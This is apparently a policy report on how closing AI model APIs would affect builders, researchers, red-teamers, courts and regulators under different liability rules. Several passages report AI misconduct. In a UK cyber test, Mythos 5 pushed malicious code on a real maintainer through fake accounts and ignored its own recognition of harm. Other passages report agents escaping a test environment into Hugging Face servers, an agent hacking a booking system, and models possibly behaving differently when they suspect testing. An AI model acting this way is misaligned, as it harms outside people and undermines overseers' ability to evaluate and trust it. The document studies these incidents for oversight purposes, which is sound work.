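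The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Cognition then agreed to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic seems to have cared more about who would own Windsurf than about protecting its own coding tool.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of the Claude API, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its rule against using Claude to develop competing products. It said OpenAI could still use the API to compare models' performance and test their safety. A developer can evidently refuse a customer for commercial reasons and still let that customer examine its model.

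### Project Glasswing

The main example of selected-partner access is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company said that AI models had become better than almost all humans at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic wanted maintainers of important software to fix those weaknesses before attackers had similar models.

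Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or the large cloud companies, at a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

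On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet its security requirements before joining. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

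Anthropic said it was working on a general release but first needed safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such powerful tools. Roughly 200 organisations had access in June, at most about one in a thousand of the users it expected to need them.

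Access later seems to have widened. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that by the autumn, Anthropic's public price list included a successor, Mythos 5.1, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. That is 60% less than the partners had paid for the preview model. A public price suggests that Anthropic wanted more customers, though it doesn't show that anyone could sign up.

Whether Glasswing counts as closing access depends on the alternative. Thousands of API customers and academics went without a model they could have used after an ordinary launch. But Anthropic could also have kept the model entirely internal, and instead about 200 organisations gained access.

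### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security and cybersecurity, required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*.

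The order covered only some users, but all users lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which ones the order applied to. A strict liability rule could similarly lead a developer to cut off all builders if it couldn't tell careful ones from careless ones.

The withdrawal did not keep powerful models away from foreigners for long. A few weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights.

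### What would each explanation predict?

Developers have at least six possible reasons to restrict access. Each would affect different customers, and each would end for a different reason.

| Reason | Who loses access | Do the developer's own products lose the model too? | What would restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Anyone the developer hasn't vetted | Yes | Better safeguards |
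| Government order | Whoever the order covers, or everyone if the developer can't tell users apart | Yes | A change in the order, or a way to check users |
| Scarce computing power | Customers who pay least for the computing they use | Often | More chips |
| Copying by rivals | Competitors and anyone suspected of helping them | No | A change of owner, or better detection of copying |
| Higher margins | Builders whose products compete with the developer's | No | Lower profits from the developer's own products |
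| Liability for builders' mistakes | Builders in risky fields, especially small or uninsured ones | No | Insurance, indemnities or a cap on damages |

Concern about misuse best explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. The company kept the model out of its public chatbot as well as its open API, so the decision did not favour its own products over those of outside developers. Other advanced Claude models stayed on general sale. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

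The project had commercial benefits too, including publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. That makes a safety motive more plausible but doesn't rule out a commercial one.

**A shortage of computing power** is real but has also affected Anthropic's own products. The company told investors that demand exceeded its computing power and that it had changed its customers' usage limits. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing and had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter. Spending that much to serve customers suggests that the company was not using the shortage as an excuse to drop them.

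The shortage may have contributed to the Windsurf decision, since Kaplan mentioned it. It may also have made a wide release of Mythos Preview less attractive, because the model's high price suggests it was expensive to run.

Fear of **copying** could explain the decision to cut off OpenAI. It doesn't explain Glasswing well, because the launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models. Anthropic could have used contracts to limit what these companies did with the model, but a company worried mainly about copying would probably have excluded them.

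The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud companies rose from 11% in 2023 to about 48% in the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic says that the cloud companies' sales networks reach customers it could not easily reach alone. If higher margins were the main reason for moving in-house, Anthropic would probably try to sell directly to more of its customers.

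Large customers can also leave. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company warned that most of its large customers had no long-term contract. A developer that treated its builders badly to promote its own products could lose more than it gained. This risk may shrink as the developer's own products grow.

Liability would lead a developer to drop small builders in risky fields and keep customers that can pay damages. Some Glasswing partners, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, fit this pattern because they could pay almost any claim. But the Linux Foundation and open-source maintainers have far less money, and Anthropic gave maintainers priority for the next expansion. Its security requirements for partners also do more to prevent theft and misuse than to ensure that partners can pay damages.

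Google's ban on clinical uses of its API looks more like a response to liability, but a company concerned only with patient safety might write the same rule.

Concern about liability is also hard to separate from concern about misuse. If criminals used Mythos to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have to worry about both harm to patients and lawsuits. Better safeguards would reduce both risks, so a promise to reopen access once safeguards improve is consistent with either concern.

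None of this shows how developers would respond to a strict liability rule, because they made these decisions mostly under negligence and unsettled product liability law. If liability has played little part so far, one reason may be that the law still leaves most losses with victims and builders.

### Is there direct evidence of a liability motive?

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that courts might not uphold the limits on liability in its contracts, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic also said that the law was unclear about when an AI agent's actions bind the company using it, and that insurance might not cover some losses. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes that "no single insurer" might be able to pay in a catastrophe.

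If Anthropic is right, contracts and insurance, two of the cheaper alternatives to closing the API, protect a developer less than they appear to. A court may not enforce the contract, and a loss could exceed what any insurer can bear.

But a warning to investors is weak evidence of what a company will do. A company selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors may sue over anything it leaves out. Liability was also one concern among many. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's summary of risks alone has 18 items, including the risk that Anthropic's models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

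*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It examines the filings of 328 companies that had provided or used AI systems involved in harmful incidents. At the end of 2022, 13% of the companies with a current filing warned investors about at least one kind of harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. But companies seldom added a warning because of their own incidents. Only 6% of the new warnings came within a year of a similar incident involving the same company. Most companies seem to have started warning about AI in general after ChatGPT appeared.

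**Insurers' exclusions** could put more pressure on small builders than on developers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. If the clinic builder's insurer adopted such a clause, the policy wouldn't cover harm from the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen. The developer could still copy Amazon and require its builders to have insurance, but the clinic builder would need a separate policy for AI, which it might not be able to afford.

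Under joint and several liability, an exclusion would therefore give the developer more reason to drop the firm. But Verisk's clauses are optional, and an insurer that excludes AI from its ordinary policies can sell cover for it separately.

Lawsuits mostly give developers reasons not to move in-house. OpenAI faces about a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, so moving in-house would not protect the company from such claims. In other cases, patients have sued health insurers, alleging that AI systems wrongly denied them care their doctors had recommended. Those patients sued the companies that used the AI, which is what a developer selling through an API would want.

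The lawsuits so far don't prove that first-party products are more dangerous. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, and an injured person knows its name, while someone hurt by the clinic chatbot might never learn whose model it used.

The clearest withdrawal after lawsuits involved a first-party product. In November 2025, after Megan Garcia and other parents had sued it, Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but kept the service open to adults. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. Like Craigslist, it gave up the part of its business that carried the most legal risk, but here there was no outside builder to cut off.

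Contract terms don't show a growing fear of builders' claims either. Anthropic has since narrowed the indemnity it demanded from business customers in 2023, whereas a company that expected many such claims would have tried to widen it.

Developers are taking on new liability by selling agents that act for their users. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Developers evidently expect profits from agents to outweigh claims for now. On present evidence, liability has a fairly weak influence on developers, whether they sell access or finished products.

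### How often does the harm come through a builder?

A developer has more reason to fear its builders if they often cause harm. Allmendinger and colleagues provide one of the few relevant counts, although they designed their study to answer a different question.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and used AI models to identify the companies involved and the kind of harm. A human coder checked samples of the results. For 1,901 of the incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether that company had warned investors about the same kind of harm.

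Half of these incidents involved a kind of harm that the company did not disclose before the incident or in its next filing. The companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. This is some evidence that liability gets companies' attention, but disclosing a risk is much cheaper than giving up customers.

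The main count covers the company that provided the finished AI system and the company that used it. In the clinic case, these would be the six-person firm and the clinic. The count would exclude the developer because it supplied only a component.

As a check, the researchers also included the companies that had supplied components, such as general-purpose models. This added just 53 incidents, 11 through Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 10 through Meta. The 53 make up 2.7% of the new total of 1,954. Even if the 23 links that the researchers could not test were all separate incidents, the share would be about 4%.

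These figures suggest that developers face little risk from their builders so far, but they probably understate that risk. The 53 incidents are only those that entered the study because of a component supplier. An incident involving a chatbot that another listed company built on a Google model could already be among the original 1,901. Many of those 1,901 incidents have nothing to do with an API, however, including a large number that involve Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

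The study also leaves out companies that did not file regular reports with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to some of the most widely used models. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, even without counting products that other companies built on its models. And because the databases rely on news reports, they miss injuries that no journalist covered, which could include the clinic patient's.

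## What would researchers and red-teamers lose?

A researcher learns very little from one bad answer a model gives about warfarin. To find out how often the model makes the mistake, what causes it and whether an update has fixed it, the researcher needs more access than a patient has.

### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access, a tester sends text to the model and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can inspect all of the model's internal calculations and train it further.

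The table applies these levels to the clinic example. It lists the finished chatbot separately because its users can't control the settings. Fine-tuning also has its own row because many developers already offered it through their APIs in 2024, according to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation.

| Access | What a researcher could do | What would stay hidden |
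|---|---|---|
| Finished chatbot | Ask about warfarin as a patient would | The developer's instructions to the model, its filters and often the exact version |
| API with a fixed version | Ask thousands of times with the same settings, and repeat the test later | Why the model gets the answer wrong |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Check whether a builder's extra training makes the error more common | The model's parameters and original training data |
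| Grey-box | See how close the model came to the wrong answer when it gave the right one | Most of the internal calculations |
| White-box | Look for the calculations behind the error and for other questions that trigger it | Training data and company records, unless the developer shares them |

Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that testers red-team a model more effectively when they can see its internal state than when they can only ask it questions. Developers have some reason to refuse this access, since a tester may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. One compromise is a special API that runs the tester's analysis without revealing the model's parameters.

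### Why not just use the chatbot?

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about warfarin once in every 1,000 answers. A researcher who types 300 questions into the chatbot has a 74% chance of never seeing the error (0.999^300). With 3,000 questions, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. A short program can send 3,000 questions through an API, but a person typing one a minute would need 50 hours. The researcher would still expect to find only about three errors in 3,000 answers, too few to tell whether an update had halved the rate.

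Studies of rare errors tend to fail when a developer replaces its API with a chatbot. Limits on how many questions a user can ask make the problem worse, and the chatbot's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. The developer might also update the chatbot during the study, so the researcher unknowingly combines answers from two models. APIs don't always solve this. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers were not open enough about changes to their models, or did not keep old versions stable enough, for others to repeat a study.

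The chatbot is still the better place to study what patients see. Harrington and Vermeulen note that researchers with API access often can't examine a product's filters, which may catch an error before it reaches anyone. If a developer closed its API and kept its chatbot, outsiders could still find common mistakes, but they would mostly lose the ability to measure rare ones and explain them.

### What has changed since 2024?

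In 2024, many researchers worried about losing their accounts. Red-teamers ask for things that a developer's rules forbid, so an automatic filter can easily misclassify them as criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that developers often claimed to support independent research without saying which tests would break their rules. Developers often enforced those rules loosely, but the risk of a ban could still deter researchers. The paper proposed a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to ban or sue people who test a model in good faith.

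Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers that year, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some gave researchers cheaper API access or invited them to test models before release. Few offered a good way to appeal an account suspension, and the existing safe harbours may have been too weak to remove researchers' fear of a lawsuit. Charnock's co-author Casper and other colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send questions to a model can't examine it rigorously.

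By January 2026, some invited testers had more time and could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Charnock and colleagues found that access varied from one evaluation to the next and usually lasted days instead of weeks. Two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model may call for white-box access.

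These improvements went to testers developers had chosen. An academic with an ordinary API account still depends heavily on the developer's goodwill, since Anthropic, for example, can end a contract for any reason. A safe harbour would help, but only if the researcher can get an account. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, only by invitation through Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

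### The UK's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment that ordinary customers could not have run. It asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI could switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it let the agents use the open internet.

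AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepted some of the blame because it had given agents faulty instructions in some runs and had no real-time monitoring designed to catch this behaviour.

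*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined why the model had done it. The team could read the model's full chain of thought, and AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each organisation see the unredacted transcripts.

The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the moment before the attack, this time in a simulation, and changed its summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample, although when the researchers asked it directly, it generally said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

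They then gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in only 0.3%. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident of that, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of samples.

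The researchers also lacked the information about training they needed to explain Mythos 5's behaviour with confidence. Even a government tester with unusually good access could not determine whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising a test.

### Does it matter who chooses the tester?

Although Anthropic had invited AISI, the institute still published findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. But AISI is a publicly funded government body, and a small organisation that needs to be invited back might be more careful about what it publishes. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also voluntary, so either company could presumably end it.

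The developer can also influence what an invited tester studies. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that companies may favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Developers have less influence over uninvited testers. Longpre and colleagues cite an artist who helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", which its developer had little reason to ask anyone to investigate. Uninvited scrutiny was also useful in the UK case, where a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious examined it in a secure environment.

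Outside researchers can answer some questions only if the developer invites them in, because the evidence is on its servers. After Claude models broke into outside systems during another company's tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and the second found no other incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. An outsider with an API account could not check that result. Anthropic agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree.

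Ideally, developers would allow both kinds of testing. Outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought of, and invited testers could use their deeper access to find out how common and serious those problems were. If a developer closed its API, it would lose the outsiders' tests, and the invited testers would have fewer leads.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Deep access also depends on employees being willing to talk to the testers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation, and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

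Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, believes the company put its near-term interests before safety. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting and that she had asked for that access to be removed.

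OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person also worked with an outside auditor.

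The three researchers wrote in a joint letter that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also said other employees had become afraid to speak up. If so, auditors could learn less even under the same formal agreements, because employees might answer each question as narrowly as possible. Neither side's account mentions liability, so the case is better evidence of how easily auditors can lose invited access than of how companies respond to the threat of lawsuits.

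### Who pays if a test goes wrong?

Incidents like the UK test have raised questions about liability, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and a business that used the software had lost $1 million. The business could blame AISI for allowing internet access without adequate monitoring, and Anthropic for the model's behaviour. Under a negligence standard, Anthropic could reply that it had reasonably trusted a skilled government tester, which had chosen to turn off the filters.

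That reply would not help if a strict rule covered private testing, which American product liability does not. If the rule included joint and several liability, the business could collect the full $1 million from Anthropic, which would then have to seek AISI's share from the British government. A university laboratory or a small non-profit might have no money to contribute. The developer would then have the same reason to avoid such testers as it has to avoid the six-person clinic firm, and might invite only those with plenty of money or insurance.

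This risk comes mainly from agents that can act on real systems, so a worried developer could restrict tests of agents and leave other research alone. Testers can also make accidents less likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but perhaps less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access.

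Test results can also help someone sue. After the October report, Anthropic could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen this kind of attack. A victim's lawyer could quote the finding that Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say that the attack would harm a real person. The lawyer might also point to Mythos 5.1 as evidence that a safer model was possible, although AISI's doubts about why it improved would weaken that argument.

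Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from both investigating and disclosing risks. Strict liability, however, might encourage investigation while still discouraging disclosure. A developer that has to pay for every injury, including those caused by faults it never looked for, gains from finding and fixing faults early. But published faults can attract lawsuits, as they did for medical devices. Strict liability could therefore lead a developer to pay for more private testing, under contracts that limit publication, and to be less welcoming to academics who publish everything.

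Testing can also help the developer in court. In a negligence case, it could show that capable outsiders had examined the model before release. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which makes the quality of red-teaming a factor, a company that allowed less than a week for testing might get little credit. Under a general strict liability rule, the developer would get no credit at all, although the testing might still prevent the injury. Critics who fear that strict liability would reduce outside scrutiny therefore have a stronger case against a general rule than against one that requires a defect.

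### Could open-weight models fill the gap?

Researchers who lose access to an API can still study open-weight models for as long as they like, without an account that a developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta's Llama models were popular with red-teamers in 2024 partly for this reason.

The best open models are also fairly close to the closed ones in some areas. In 2026, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American closed models. A researcher can use an open model to learn a lot about how such models work in general, or to develop a new test before trying it on a closed model.

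But a fault in one model may not exist in another. Mythos 5 often attempted the attack, while Mythos 5.1, from the same company, almost never did. A study of DeepSeek could easily have missed the problem in Mythos 5, and the clinic patient can't learn from it how often the model behind the chatbot is wrong about warfarin. Studying open weights also doesn't show researchers a closed product's filters or how people use it.

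AISI's comparison measures the gap from the date a closed model is released. If developers kept their strongest models internal for longer, the models researchers could download might be more than four to seven months behind, and outsiders would have no good way to measure the difference.

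## What would regulators and courts still see?

Courts and regulators can see things that no academic or invited tester can, because they can order a developer to hand over its test results, emails and logs. They can do this whether the developer sells an API, a chatbot or nothing. But they can obtain only records that exist, and the threat of lawsuits affects what a company investigates and writes down.

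### Why might a developer avoid testing?

Any company that finds a danger in its product may lose customers if the news gets out, so it has some reason not to look. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives it more reason. If a developer tests its model on questions about warfarin and records some bad answers, it can show a court that it was careful. But it has also given the clinic patient's lawyer evidence that the model can cause this injury and that the developer knew, which could lead to punitive damages.

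Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods are also tempted to stay ignorant of risks, but regulators can make them test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers have more reason to stay ignorant because no comparable rules apply to them.

Wagner (1997) described the problem for chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness has to prove that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer never studied the question, there may be no proof, so doing no research can make the manufacturer safer in court.

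Harm from a chatbot's bad advice is often easier to trace than harm from a chemical. The clinic patient may have a copy of the conversation, and the bleeding could start within days. Proof is harder if a hacker used an unknown model, or if a user who was already mentally ill took his own life after months of conversation.

Strict liability would reduce the pressure to avoid testing, because an email about a skipped test would matter less. But Ramakrishnan calls this a partial solution at most, because evidence that a company behaved badly could still lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering or as punishment. Legislators could abolish those awards, but developers would then have less reason to be careful.

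The rest of the pressure on developers would increase. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove little besides what caused the harm, so a test that supplies that proof would do more damage to the developer's case.

Suppose, with invented figures, a strictly liable developer can pay $50,000 for a study of its model's advice on medicines. There is a 50% chance the model has a fault that will cost patients $1 million. If the study finds the fault, the developer can at most halve the harm, at no extra cost.

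| How often victims can prove the cause | Developer's expected cost without the study | Developer's expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% of the time without the study, 60% with it | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The study always benefits society, because it costs $50,000 and prevents $250,000 of expected harm. If victims can always prove the cause, the developer benefits too, so it pays for the study. If they usually can't, the study costs the developer an extra $150,000, mostly because it helps victims win their cases.

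Under negligence, a court might decide that a developer that ran the study and halved the harm had been careful enough. The developer would then pay only for the study, so testing would cost at most $50,000 more than not testing. But if the court decided that nobody should have released a model with half the danger remaining, the study would be evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to look for risks, which is consistent with the first row of the table. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) reaches a similar result for disclosure. In that paper's model, a strictly liable company pays for all the harm it causes, so its customers don't mind the risk and the company gains nothing by hiding it.

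If the company faces only negligence liability, or none, it wants to keep bad results quiet. Polinsky and Shavell find that in that case, a law forcing it to publish what it learns may lead it to do less research. In theory, strict liability avoids this problem, but only if victims can prove their cases and the company can pay. Those conditions are more likely to hold for the clinic patient than for the victims of an anonymous cyberattack.

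Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to weaken the people inside a company who argue for testing. Under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its managers that good testing might one day save it from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, testing can still prevent an accident, but it gives the company no defence if one happens. More decisions may then go to programmers and businesspeople who worry less about risk.

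### What do lawsuits bring out?

Lawsuits also uncover risks that companies and regulators have missed or kept quiet. *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (Kesselheim and Avorn, 2007) reviewed lawsuits over several widely used medicines. In each case, the litigation produced new data about side effects, helped experts reassess the risk and changed how companies or regulators behaved. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that lawyers investigating accidents have helped start car recalls.

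The drug cases depended partly on records that regulators had required. Drug companies must run trials before selling a medicine, so lawyers had data to ask for. A lawyer who sues an AI developer might find that nobody ran the relevant test.

Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that the public learns more from negligence suits than from strict liability suits. To prove negligence, a victim has to investigate the company's safety procedures, its internal arguments and the precautions it rejected. Under strict liability, a victim can win without that evidence and so has less reason to look for it. The publicity matters because harm to a company's reputation may deter it more than the damages it pays.

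If Jacob and Shapira are right, strict liability could reduce what outsiders learn even if every developer kept its API open. Ramakrishnan finds the argument persuasive to a degree but objects to making injured people carry out expensive investigations for the public's benefit. Victims also have a reason to investigate even when they don't need to prove fault, because evidence of bad conduct can increase their damages.

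Early suits against OpenAI support this reply. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025. The estate alleged that OpenAI had brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, squeezing months of planned safety tests into one week, and that chief executive Sam Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. In a later suit, First County Bank alleged that Microsoft had approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short.

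The Raine suit made these accusations although it claimed strict product liability as well as negligence. But the negligence claim required evidence of fault, so the suit doesn't show how hard victims would look for such evidence under strict liability alone. The accusations are also unproven. OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for mental health risks, and that the model had passed. It also said that Raine had been mentally ill before using the chatbot. Discovery can help a court decide between such accounts, but a settlement may keep the documents private.

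Lawyers also need someone who can explain the documents. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for AI developers, and some may still own shares in them. Their organisations depend on developers for access, which they could lose if a tester testified for a victim. An academic who had studied the model through an open API might be able to testify instead, but fewer academics would know the model well if the developer closed the API.

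### Do safety records protect a company?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that detailed safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. They cite research on nuclear operators, drawing on judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where companies must document software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it.

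Test records may be especially useful if the rest of the industry is careless. In a 1932 American case, a court found that a tugboat's owner should have provided a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo the tugboat lost. An AI developer therefore can't excuse skipping a test because its competitors skip it too, but a record of having run the test could help.

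This argument is much stronger under negligence than under a general strict liability rule, where good records might do little more than protect the developer from punitive damages. Regulators also require nuclear operators and aircraft makers to keep records.

A regulator could also receive a complete set of documents from a developer and still learn little. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

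Companies have more choice about their records in cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on responses to computer break-ins. After a break-in, a company often lets lawyers run the investigation, because customers whose data was stolen may sue and American law keeps some communications with lawyers out of discovery.

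Schwarcz and colleagues found that the lawyers often told technical investigators not to put recommendations for improvement in writing. The lawyers also limited which employees could see the findings, and some investigators produced no written report. The company's own security staff could then struggle to learn what had gone wrong. One reason for the caution was a 2020 ruling that the bank Capital One had to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, even though its lawyers had commissioned it.

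This is the most direct evidence here that fear of litigation can make safety investigations worse. The interviews can't show how many later break-ins a better report would have prevented. AI developers would have much the same incentive. After the clinic patient's injury, a developer's lawyer might tell the engineers to fix the model without recording why it failed.

Strict liability might make companies slightly more willing to share reports on their mistakes, because those reports would no longer decide whether they had to pay. But the reports could still prove that the model caused the injury. AI developers have sometimes been more open. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic published its own analyses of similar incidents, but both did so before facing many lawsuits from the victims of such attacks.

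### What must developers report?

Reporting laws can make a developer disclose risks it would prefer to keep private. The most relevant are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
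| Main target | Developers of the largest models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Developers of large general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Models used only internally | Partly covered | Partly covered | Mostly outside the law |

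Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan has to cover internal use, including the danger that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of that danger, normally every three months.

A developer that keeps a model entirely internal avoids one important duty. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model when the developer makes it available to outsiders, including through a first-party chatbot or a version for selected partners. The summaries on internal use go to the state, which does not have to release them under its public records law.

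The final version of New York's law largely follows California's, so it should cover internal use in much the same way. It gives developers less time than California's does to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

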